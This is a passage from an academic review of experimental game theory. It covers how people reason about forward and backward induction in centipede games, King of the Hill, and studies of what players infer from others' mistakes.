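Schipper and Zhou note that only 8 per cent of second movers in Cooper and colleagues' data failed to ask for the small share, the reply that strong level-3 thinking requires. They take this as a sign that few people lacked forward induction. But the other 92 per cent may not have used it, because an ordinary level-2 player also asks for the small share, as does anyone who thinks the first mover is entitled to the large one.

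### From coordination games to perfect information

In these games, as in Game 1, the second mover's inference takes two rounds of elimination. Second movers gave way at high rates in two of the three experiments, which suggests that most people can reason through two rounds, even if focal points explain part of those rates.

The inference is harder for the second mover to accept in Game 1, where she must suppose that the first mover has misjudged her. Even if she readily sees a purpose in entering a coordination game, she could still think that b was a slip. The coordination games also do not test forward induction against backward induction in the sense used for Game 1, since backward induction alone allows either equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, players can settle on one because of a focal point or a first-mover advantage, but after b in Game 1 there is only one subgame-perfect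 continuation. Slips and generosity are therefore more important alternative explanations in Game 1.

Strong level-k thinking applies to perfect-information games, and Schipper and Zhou work it out for Reny's game, which has the same structure as Game 1. With uniform starting beliefs, first movers at every level stop immediately. A second mover who sees b cannot explain the move by any level, so she goes back to believing that e and f are equally likely. She therefore chooses d, as extensive-form rationalizability prescribes, but only because she treats the first mover as if he moved at random.

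In Game 2, where stopping gives him only 2, a level-1 first mover plays b;f, which gives him 2.25 on average, and a level-2 first mover tries the bluff b;e. Second movers at levels 1 and 2 therefore choose d, while those at level 3 and above expect the bluff and choose c. A mixture of these players would produce much the same pattern as in the second Groningen experiment. The minority of students who chose c more often in Game 2 would be interpreting b as purposeful there, but not in Game 1.

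## Centipede games between people

In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, define it by two conditions. First, a player gets more by stopping at her next turn than by stopping now, so she has a reason to continue. Second, continuing is risky, because she gets less than by stopping now if the other player stops next. Game 2 meets both conditions, so it is a short centipede game. Game 1 fails the first condition, because the first mover gets 4 by stopping on turn 1 and only 3 by stopping on turn 3.

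Because of the first condition, forward induction prescribes the same moves as backward induction. A player who continues may always be hoping to stop at his next turn with more money. Extensive-form rationalizability first removes the plans that stop latest, as in Game 2, so after an unexpected move, the strongest hypothesis consistent with that move is that the player will stop at his next turn. His opponent's best reply is to stop before then. Iriberri and colleagues note that only the backward-induction solution is extensive-form rationalizable in these games. People who continue therefore depart from both theories, which prescribe stopping at every turn.

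### The 1992 experiment and what followed

Rosenthal's original game had ten turns, and its name comes from Binmore's 100-turn version. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) first tested the game in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. In their six-turn game, the total payoff doubles each time a player continues.

| Turn | Who moves | Payoffs if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
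| 1 | First mover | 40, 10 |
| 2 | Second mover | 20, 80 |
| 3 | First mover | 160, 40 |
| 4 | Second mover | 80, 320 |
| 5 | First mover | 640, 160 |
| 6 | Second mover | 320, 1280 |
| – | Nobody stops | 2560, 640 |

By continuing on turn 1, the first mover risks 20 for a chance to gain 120. This departs from the theory, but it is worthwhile if he thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the second mover will continue too. The same threshold applies at every later turn except the last.

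EconPort's teaching page *The Centipede Game* reports that the first mover stopped immediately in 7 per cent of four-turn games, 1 per cent of six-turn games and 15 per cent of games with higher payoffs. Of all 662 games, 37 ended on the first turn, and most lasted into the middle or later turns.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by uncertainty about what the other player wants. If players think there is a small chance of meeting an altruist, then in equilibrium even selfish players sometimes continue early on, and they become more likely to stop as the pile grows. McKelvey and Palfrey assumed that 5 per cent of people always continue. Moderate altruism is enough to make a player continue on the last turn, when the second mover can give up 640 to give the first mover 2,240 more. She continues if she values his money at more than two-sevenths of her own.

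Later experiments weakened this explanation. In 1996 McKelvey and Palfrey, with Mark Fey, tested a game in which the total payoff stays constant, so continuing cannot increase the pair's combined earnings. At first, fewer than half of the pairs stopped immediately, but more did so with experience. The researchers found no sign of players who always continue. They instead used quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make them less often when they would lose more by them, and expect the same of others. Experience may matter in the original game too. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports that play moved somewhat faster toward immediate stopping.

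Chess players seemed a good test of whether people continue because they cannot reason backward. In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had chess players play the six-turn game above. They stopped much earlier than students did, and grandmasters always stopped on the first turn. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a data-analysis exercise on chess players' centipede games, reports that 73 per cent of games played by Federation Masters, who hold a lower title, ended on turn 1 and none went past turn 3. But in 2011 Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported that chess players who had used backward induction in other games did not use it in centipede games, and suggested that the players might have seen the game as one of cooperation.

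These results conflict only if skill at backward induction is enough to make someone stop. With the payoffs above, a selfish chess master should stop at once only if he is at least six-sevenths sure that his opponent would stop next. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players continued more often against students than against one another, as we would expect if they adjusted their play to their opponents. Two equally skilled groups could therefore play very differently because their members expected different things of each other.

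The 1992 game also makes it hard to tell explanations apart, because limited reasoning and altruism both predict long games. Suppose a level-1 player thinks her opponent is equally likely to choose each of his four possible stopping plans, including never stopping. A level-1 first mover expects 745 from never stopping and only 40 from stopping at once. A level-1 second mover stops at turn 6, a level-2 first mover at turn 5, and a level-3 second mover at turn 4. No selfish player at levels 1 to 3 stops at her first opportunity.

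Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 six-turn games to distinguish between the explanations. The players' combined payoff grew in some games, stayed constant or shrank in others, and rose and fell in the rest. The 151 students in Bilbao played all 16 without learning any results in between. In most games only about 10 per cent stopped at their first turn, but behavior was closer to the theory when the combined payoff stayed constant or shrank. In an analysis that divided the participants among the competing models, level-k reasoning described many of those who departed from the theory, and quantal response equilibrium described many of the others. Altruism and dislike of inequality explained almost nothing.

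### What players wanted and what they expected

Iriberri and colleagues inferred preferences from choices, whereas Healy asked participants directly about their preferences and beliefs. His participants played one six-turn game four times with different opponents and answered these questions in the last two rounds. He varied how much a player risked by continuing. The table gives the stakes on the first turn.

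| | Low risk | Higher risk | Winner takes nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 36 | 62 |
| Loss if the other stops next | $1 | $2 | $14 |
| Gain if the other continues | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| Chance of the other continuing needed | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| Cases where a player preferred to continue regardless | 44% | 9% | 9% |
| Endings in the last round | None before turn 4 | Over two-thirds by turn 2 | 68% on turn 1, none after turn 3 |

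Healy's counts give a rough breakdown of the 244 decisions to continue before the last turn in the low-risk game. About 105 came from players who preferred to continue whatever the other player did next. Another 106 came from players who lacked that preference but for whom continuing was best given what they expected. The remaining 33 fitted neither the player's reported preferences nor her beliefs. So preferences and beliefs each directly account for a little over 40 per cent of these decisions.

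The beliefs were reasonable because players with altruistic preferences were common enough, and continued often enough, to give an opponent a 39 per cent chance of meeting one who would continue. A selfish player needed only a one-in-six chance to justify continuing. More than half of the other players put the chance of continuing above 39 per cent. It is less clear that they had altruism in mind, since selfish players mostly guessed that their opponents were selfish too. Those who thought the opponent more rational expected him to continue slightly more, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

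Fewer people continued when doing so was expensive, and most of their decisions to continue did not fit what they themselves reported. Only 23 of 54 such decisions fitted the players' reports in the higher-risk game, and 8 of 36 in the winner-take-all game. Healy suspects that a few careless participants in every treatment account for much of this mismatch.

Iriberri and colleagues object that games in which the total payoff grows exaggerate the role of altruism. The objection has some merit, but their own method could also miss part of that role. A selfish player who continues because she expects to meet altruists may look like a level-k reasoner from her choices alone. In Healy's low-risk game, half of the continuation that could be explained came from people without altruistic preferences.

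Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked second movers what they expected the first mover to do and what they thought the first mover believed. In the three-turn game, the first mover could stop for payoffs of (20, 10), the second could then stop for (10, 40), and if neither stopped, the first chose between (40, 30) and (25, 45). In another version, the payoffs always totaled 50, but a selfish player needed as much confidence in her opponent to continue as in the first version. The 120 students in Pittsburgh each played one version for 15 rounds.

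First movers predicted whether the second mover would continue. Second movers divided 100 per cent among six possible combinations of the first mover's plan and prediction, according to how likely they thought each was, and did so again if the first mover continued. Forward induction suggests that a first mover who continues plans to stop on turn 3 and expects the second mover to continue on turn 2. Wang found that second movers were seldom certain of this combination in either version.

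That is the most direct evidence on strong belief from a centipede game, but the test is strict. A second mover who assigned the combination a probability of 95 per cent would fail it, and the payment rule gives risk-averse people a reason to hedge. The yes-or-no prediction also misclassifies some rational first movers. A first mover who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the second mover will continue should continue himself, since a one-third chance is enough, but he should predict that she will stop. Wang counts him as irrational and therefore concludes that a second mover who describes him correctly doubts his rationality.

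In the version where the total grew, both first and second movers continued more often, and first movers more often expected the second mover to continue (p-values between about 0.04 and 0.06). Choices also matched stated beliefs less often. Because the confidence a selfish player needed to continue was the same in both versions, Wang attributes the difference to some players wanting a larger total and other players being aware of this.

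Healy also tried to test whether second movers still believe the first mover is rational after an unexpected move. This required second movers who were confident that the first mover was rational and would stop, but who then saw the first mover continue. Nobody had these expectations in the low-risk game, and although people did in the winner-take-all game, first movers rarely continued. Healy could also record second movers' new beliefs only if they continued themselves, which left ten observations. In the few cases where second movers had been confident that the first mover was rational and would stop, their belief in the first mover's rationality held steady or rose. This is consistent with strong belief, but second movers who lost that belief and stopped would be missing from the data.

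### Asking for a plan before play

The strategy method avoids this loss of data. The experimenter asks every player for a plan before play begins, then works out the outcome from the two plans. In a six-turn game each player has three turns, so there are eight full plans for stopping or continuing at each turn. Most experimenters ask only where, if anywhere, the player would first stop, which leaves four reduced plans.

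In standard theory this simplification makes no difference, because it merges only plans that lead to the same endings. But it matters in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, which *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) develops for sequential games. A player above level 0 believes that all the others are at lower levels, initially in their true proportions, and revises these proportions as she sees the others move. She considers every move possible, because level-0 players choose at random.

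A level-0 player who moves turn by turn stops at her first opportunity half the time. If she instead picks at random from the four reduced plans, she stops there only a quarter of the time. The other players expect this and also wait longer, because payoffs grow as the game continues. If she picks at random from the eight full plans, she again stops at her first opportunity half the time, because four of them begin by stopping. The model therefore predicts that games end later with reduced plans than with turn-by-turn play or full plans, and that the latter two do not differ.

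Lin and Palfrey checked the first prediction against data from four games that Iriberri and her colleagues had some people play turn by turn and others play by submitting reduced plans. Turn-by-turn play ended earlier than play by reduced plans in the three games where the model predicts an effect, but not in the fourth.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* reports a larger test from 2025, in which 192 people at two Californian universities played six games under all three methods. The average game ended at turn 4.00 with reduced plans, 3.86 with full plans and 3.86 in turn-by-turn play, counting a game in which nobody stopped as ending at turn 7. Games with reduced plans therefore lasted about a seventh of a turn longer than games under either other method, a small but significant difference in both comparisons. Practice might explain the gap with turn-by-turn play, which always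 came last, but it cannot easily explain the gap with full plans, because half of the sessions began with full plans and half with reduced plans.

The model predicted the size of the effect less well. Using an average level of 1.25, estimated from a pilot with 16 people, the experimenters had chosen three games in which the model predicted a large difference and three in which it predicted a small one. The observed differences were no larger in the first three games than in the second three. Adding quantal responses to the model improved the fit, so part of the effect probably comes from ordinary errors whose frequency depends on how many options people see.

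These results favor full plans for studying replies to off-path moves. In Game 1, a second mover choosing at random would stop after *b* half the time if she picked from the four full plans, but only a third of the time if she picked from the shorter list of *c*, *d;g* and *d;h*. An experimenter who used the shorter list could mistake the extra continuation for forward induction, although a comparison between Games 1 and 2 would largely cancel it out. The experiment compared where games ended, so it cannot show whether people would carry out their full plans at turns that play rarely reaches, which is the question that matters most here.

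The model also gives a benchmark for that comparison. In Game 1, as under strong level-k thinking, a second mover who sees *b* treats the first mover as choosing at random and plays *d*. She also plays *d* in Game 2 because, with an average level of 1.25, she gives *f* a probability of at least one-half at any level above 0, even if she allows for the bluff *b;e*. She learns from the first mover's choice, but the forgone payoff does not change her reply.

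### A game designed to favor backward induction

In a centipede game, a player who sees an unexpected move must predict the next move of someone who has just departed from the theory. Dufwenberg and Van Essen removed this difficulty with King of the Hill, in which players in a line each decide only once whether to charge. They ran it at the University of Alabama, asking participants what they would do in each position before assigning the positions. They also tested a ring version, in which everyone who has not yet been king decides at the same time and a random draw picks the new king from those who charge.

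The table shows how many people gave the complete backward-induction plan.

| | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 87% | 79% |
| Three players | 24% | 4% |
| Four players | 19% | 0% |
| Three players, after playing with two | 59% | 42% |
| Four players, after playing with two | 43% | 17% |

Doubts about rivals partly explain the lower figures for the ring, where several rivals can charge at once and a small doubt about each adds up. In the three-player ring, charging first is best only if each rival follows the theory with probability of at least 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the line.

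Doubt about the other players hardly justifies staying put in the three-player line, however. The first player should charge because the second will stay put for fear of the third. At least 19 of the 21 participants without practice planned to stay put in second position, so a first player who charged would have kept the hill about nine times in ten. Charging would have earned more than 7 dollars on average, compared with a certain 4 dollars for staying put. Yet the most common plan was to stay put in every position except the last, which guarantees that a player is never dethroned.

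These failures cannot come from how people interpret a surprising move, because the player who made it has no more choices. They also count against forward induction, because the two theories imply the same choices in this game when players judge each opponent separately. Many participants apparently stopped reasoning after one or two steps, or did not trust others to reason that far. Playing the two-player game first helped considerably, which suggests that some participants could follow the longer argument once they had worked through its last two steps.

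## What people infer from someone else's mistake

Healy found that selfish players may continue in a centipede game because they expect to meet altruists, so a surprising move there may not be a mistake. Gonçalves and colleagues wanted a setting in which the same person moves twice and a surprising first move is almost certainly a mistake, so they removed the opponent. They had 225 people in the UK make simple choices between sums of money for themselves, and another 225 predict those choices for a bonus.

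### Two boxes and four balls

In nine one-shot rounds, each chooser saw a box containing two balls marked with sums of money and picked one. The lower sum was £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the other was higher by £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20. In 27 two-stage rounds, she first chose between two such boxes and then picked a ball from the box she had chosen. One round, selected at random, determined her bonus.

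Suppose one box holds balls worth £1.65 and £0.45, and another holds balls worth £1.55 and £0.95. Taking the second box is an off-path move, because its better ball is worth 10 pence less than the better ball in the first. If the player then picks the £0.95 ball, she makes a second mistake. The second box can also appear on its own, or as the better of two boxes, so Gonçalves and colleagues could compare how often people chose the worse ball from it in each situation.

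Predictors saw the same boxes and gave a probability for each choice. In two-stage rounds, they also imagined being matched with someone who took a particular box, and predicted which ball that person picked. They did this for both boxes, and every prediction had the same chance of counting toward a £3 bonus. So even a predictor who thought nobody would take the worse box had a reason to answer carefully, unlike a player who bets on off-path moves during a game.

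### Mistakes come from a few people

Choosers picked the lower sum in 2.37 per cent of one-shot rounds. They made an off-path move in 5.73 per cent of two-stage rounds in which one box had a better top prize.

| | Choosers | Predictors' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sum, box shown on its own | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Worse box in the first stage | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Lower sum after taking the better box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
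| Lower sum after taking the worse box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

Choosers picked the lower sum more often after an off-path move than in one-shot rounds, by more than 10 percentage points. This estimate comes from only about 340 off-path moves and has a margin of error of about 6 points, but the increase is clearly not zero.

Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the increase to selection. Suppose that 95 people in 100 choose badly 1 per cent of the time and the other five do so 30 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is then about 2.5 per cent. But the five careless people make about 61 per cent of the errors, so someone who has just made one has a 19 per cent chance of making another. The chance is higher because the first error makes it more likely that the person is one of the five, not because anyone has become more careless.

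The choosers' records fit this explanation. Most choosers never picked a lower sum. Those who picked lower sums more often in one-shot rounds also made more off-path moves (correlation of 0.64) and more second-stage errors (0.71).

Costlier first mistakes were also stronger evidence of carelessness. According to the fitted regression, choosers who gave up 10 pence by taking the worse box then picked the lower sum about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for those who gave up a pound. This contradicts a textbook argument, quoted by Gonçalves and colleagues, that off-path moves can be ignored because such a move is an "extremely unlikely 'mistake' that is unlikely to occur again".

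Some off-path moves may have been precautions against a later mistake. Choosers took the worse box more often when its lower ball was worth more than the lower ball in the other box, and predictors expected more off-path moves in these cases too. In the example above, taking the second box costs the chooser 10 pence if she then picks correctly but saves her 50 pence if she picks wrongly. This is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of picking wrongly is more than one in six. No one-shot problem had an error rate above 4.44 per cent, so few people had good reason to take this precaution.

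### How much the predictors learned

Predictors overestimated how often choosers made mistakes in general, but inferred too little when asked to suppose that a chooser had already made one. Choosers were about seven times as likely to pick the lower sum after taking the worse box as after taking the better one. Predictors put the ratio at about 1.4.

Predictors still overestimated, on average, how often players would err again after an off-path move, because their initial estimates were so high. But they underestimated this when the first mistake was costly. The fitted lines for choices and predictions cross where that mistake costs about 70 pence. After a mistake that cost a pound, players erred again about 25 per cent of the time, while predictors expected about 19 per cent.

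To measure how much of the available information predictors used, Gonçalves and colleagues adapted a regression developed by the economist David Grether:

ln(odds after the move) = β₀ × ln(odds before the move) + β₁ × ln(likelihood ratio).

The odds are the odds of a second-stage error. The likelihood ratio is how often people who go on to err make the first move, divided by how often everyone else does. Gonçalves and colleagues calculated this ratio from the actual choices and derived the odds before the move from each predictor's own estimates. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and knows the true ratio has β₀ and β₁ both equal to 1.

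The estimate of β₀ was 0.967, but β₁ was only 0.107, so predictors used about one ninth of the information in the first move. When Gonçalves and colleagues estimated β₁ separately by type of move, it was 0.365 for on-path moves and about 0.09 for off-path moves. At 0.09, a predictor who should multiply the odds of an error by eight multiplies them by only 1.2.

The figure of one ninth probably exaggerates the shortfall. The off-path moves were spread over 35 pairs of boxes, so the likelihood ratio for a typical pair is estimated from about ten moves, and noise in that estimate pulls β₁ toward zero. Comparing the overall averages in the table instead suggests that predictors used a little under a fifth of the information, which is still very little.

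Such weak learning matters for the explanation that second movers in the Groningen experiment took b as a sign of carelessness. In the earlier example with one careless first mover in ten, a second mover who used only one ninth of the information in b would put the chance of f at about 6 per cent in Game 2, instead of 26 per cent, and under 7 per cent in Game 1, instead of 42 per cent, so she would stop in both games. Inferences about carelessness could then make play differ between the games only among people who already thought f almost likely enough to justify continuing.

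### Predictors who ruled out mistakes

Twenty-nine predictors, more than one in eight, gave the worse box a probability of zero every time. Gonçalves and colleagues call these predictors perfection believers. When they had to suppose that someone had taken the worse box, they still expected almost no further errors (0.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent in one-shot rounds). Predictors who gave the worse box an average probability of up to 5 per cent also showed no significant increase in expected errors. The increase was largest, at 7.8 percentage points, among those whose average was between 20 and 30 per cent.

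The perfection believers most closely match the second mover in the theory, who is certain of a before play begins. They went on expecting correct choices from people who had taken the worse box, as backward induction assumes, rather than concluding that those people were very bad with money.

Some of the 29 may have been in a hurry. Entering zero for every mistake is quick, and predictors who took longer tended to expect more mistakes. We therefore can't tell how many had thought about the off-path case and decided it was a one-off slip.

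The experiment tests whether people treat a deviation as an isolated slip or as a sign that someone is prone to error. It does not test forward induction, because whatever a chooser might aim for in the worse box, she could do better in the other. Extensive-form rationalizability therefore allows a predictor to expect either ball after an off-path move, just as it allows either e or f after b in Game 1 when stopping pays more than 6. No prediction after such a move could be evidence against the theory.

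### Taking advantage of a weak opponent

A player's own choices can also show that she expects someone to make a mistake. The chess players who continued more often against students than against one another may have expected the students to make mistakes, but they may equally have expected them to be more generous. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) removed this ambiguity by using a game that only one player can win.

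Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by answering each move with one that brings the pair's total to four. Before play, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and the computer carries out one of the two requests at random. The winner gets 500 points if they went first and 200 if they went second, and the loser gets 50.

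An expert can go second and earn a certain 200, or go first and hope for a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is p, going first has an expected payoff of 50 + 450p, which is more than 200 when p is above one third.

In Rampal's first experiment, 74 people at Ohio State University played 12 rounds among themselves. By the last round, under 3 per cent asked to go first. Rampal then mixed them with 80 newcomers and told everyone whether each opponent was experienced. The experienced players asked to go first significantly more often against newcomers. They weren't being generous, because they won all 15 games in which a mistake gave them the chance.

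The second experiment, with 48 experienced players and 54 newcomers, is closer to the problem of the unexpected move. Rampal used 13 items and no longer revealed who was experienced. Before each game, every player played a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes. Experienced players then saw their opponent's moves and result from that game. They could be fairly sure that a loss was a real mistake, because a player who lost to the computer on purpose sacrificed more than they could gain in the next game.

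Experienced players asked to go first more often when the opponent had lost to the computer (p < 0.01). Going first against such opponents earned more on average than going second. The players who had done best against the computer in training seemed to respond most to an opponent's loss, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Unlike the predictors in Gonçalves and colleagues' study, these players drew a useful conclusion from someone's mistake. The two results are compatible. A request to go first shows only that a player thinks a mistake is likely enough, so Rampal could not measure whether players learned as much as they should have. His players had also practiced the game, and the opponent made the mistake in almost the same task. Even so, they did not respond to the opponent's result in the first round after the newcomers joined.

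Rampal's data also suggest that an early mistake need not predict a late one. In the first four training rounds of the first experiment, players made mistakes 35 per cent of the time with eight items left but only 2 per cent of the time with four left. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) explains this by supposing that some players see only a few moves ahead and that others are unsure how far those players can see. Its model fitted the first experiment better than a level-k model and slightly better than quantal response equilibrium.

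To fit the model, Rampal valued everything beyond a player's horizon at the midpoint between the worst and best payoffs still possible. Under this rule, a first mover in Game 1 or Game 2 who sees only his own next move values b at 3.5. He therefore stops in Game 1, where a pays 4, but continues in Game 2, where a pays 2. On turn 3 of Game 2, he would also value f at 3.5 and choose it over e, which pays 3. A first mover who could see one turn further would also play b in Game 2, but on turn 3 he would foresee g and choose e. A second mover who correctly attributes b to limited foresight therefore still needs to know how far ahead the first mover sees to predict his choice on turn 3.

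### Doubts about what others believe

Forward induction in Game 1 requires the second mover to think that the first mover is wrong about her. In *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Calford and Chakraborty (2021) studied such beliefs in a game where nobody moves twice, as in King of the Hill.

Four players move in order. Each can take a safe 24 points or link to another player. A link earns 30 if the other player takes the safe option and 10 if that player links to someone. Under backward induction with selfish players, the first three link to the fourth, who takes the safe 24 because linking would earn only 10. The fourth player ends up with less than everyone else and might resent this enough to link to someone, which would leave all four with 10.

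The first player should link to the fourth only if she is more than 70 per cent sure of getting 30 (10 + 20p exceeds 24 when p is above 0.7). Even if she trusts the fourth player, she should expect the second or third player to take the safe option if she thinks that player distrusts the fourth. The fourth player would then link to that player, leaving the first player with 10.

Calford and Chakraborty had 144 students in Australia play this game and three variants. Each student played two of the four versions. In one variant, once the first player links to someone, the other two must link to the same person. The first player then has to judge only the person she links to, and the beliefs of the players in between no longer matter. The researchers used the other two variants to identify people who do not reason through the sequence and people who volunteer for the safe option so that others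 can benefit.

In the original game, first players linked to the fourth player in only 16 per cent of rounds, and more than 60 per cent took the safe option. From behavior across the versions, Calford and Chakraborty estimated that 65 per cent of students trusted the last player but did not count on others to do so, and that only 7 per cent trusted the last player and were confident that others did too. In a later version of the paper, Chakraborty and Calford (2023) put the share with consistent beliefs at under 10 per cent. Trusting the last player was justified, because last players took the safe option all 13 times that the first three players linked to them. In the variant with forced links, the chosen player took the safe option 248 times out of 256.

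These estimates depend on the assumption that first players had doubts about other players' beliefs, not their reasoning ability. A student who thought the second player might get confused would also take the safe option. The variants identify some of these students, but they are simpler games, so students have less reason to worry about confusion.

If the estimates are right, most people can easily imagine others holding different beliefs. This makes the forward-induction reading of b more plausible, because the second mover has to attribute a false belief to the first mover. But the students feared that others would be too pessimistic about a selfish player, whereas the first mover who plays b has to be too optimistic about her last move. Calford and Chakraborty's results do not show that people readily attribute excessive optimism to others.

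### What each design can identify

| | Gonçalves and colleagues | Rampal's second experiment | Calford and Chakraborty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer learns about the other person | First of two choices | Play in a separate game just before | Nothing, since the analysis covers first players |
| Does that person act again? | Yes | Yes, in a new game | No |
| What the researchers record | Stated probabilities | Willingness to bet on a mistake | Choices across versions of a game |
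| What they can identify | How much people learn from a mistake | Whether experts exploit a mistake | Whether people think others share their trust |

In the first two experiments, the earlier move is a mistake by design. Calford and Chakraborty study beliefs about beliefs but leave out the earlier move. So none of the three studies shows whether people would explain a strange move by a purpose if one were available.

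The prediction method of Gonçalves and colleagues could be adapted to test this. An experimenter could have first movers in Games 1 and 2 state in advance what they would do on turn 3, then pay other people to predict whether those who played b had chosen e or f. Forward induction implies that predictions of f should be more common in Game 1. Adding a version in which stopping pays more than 6 would help separate purpose from carelessness, as it would with second movers' own replies.
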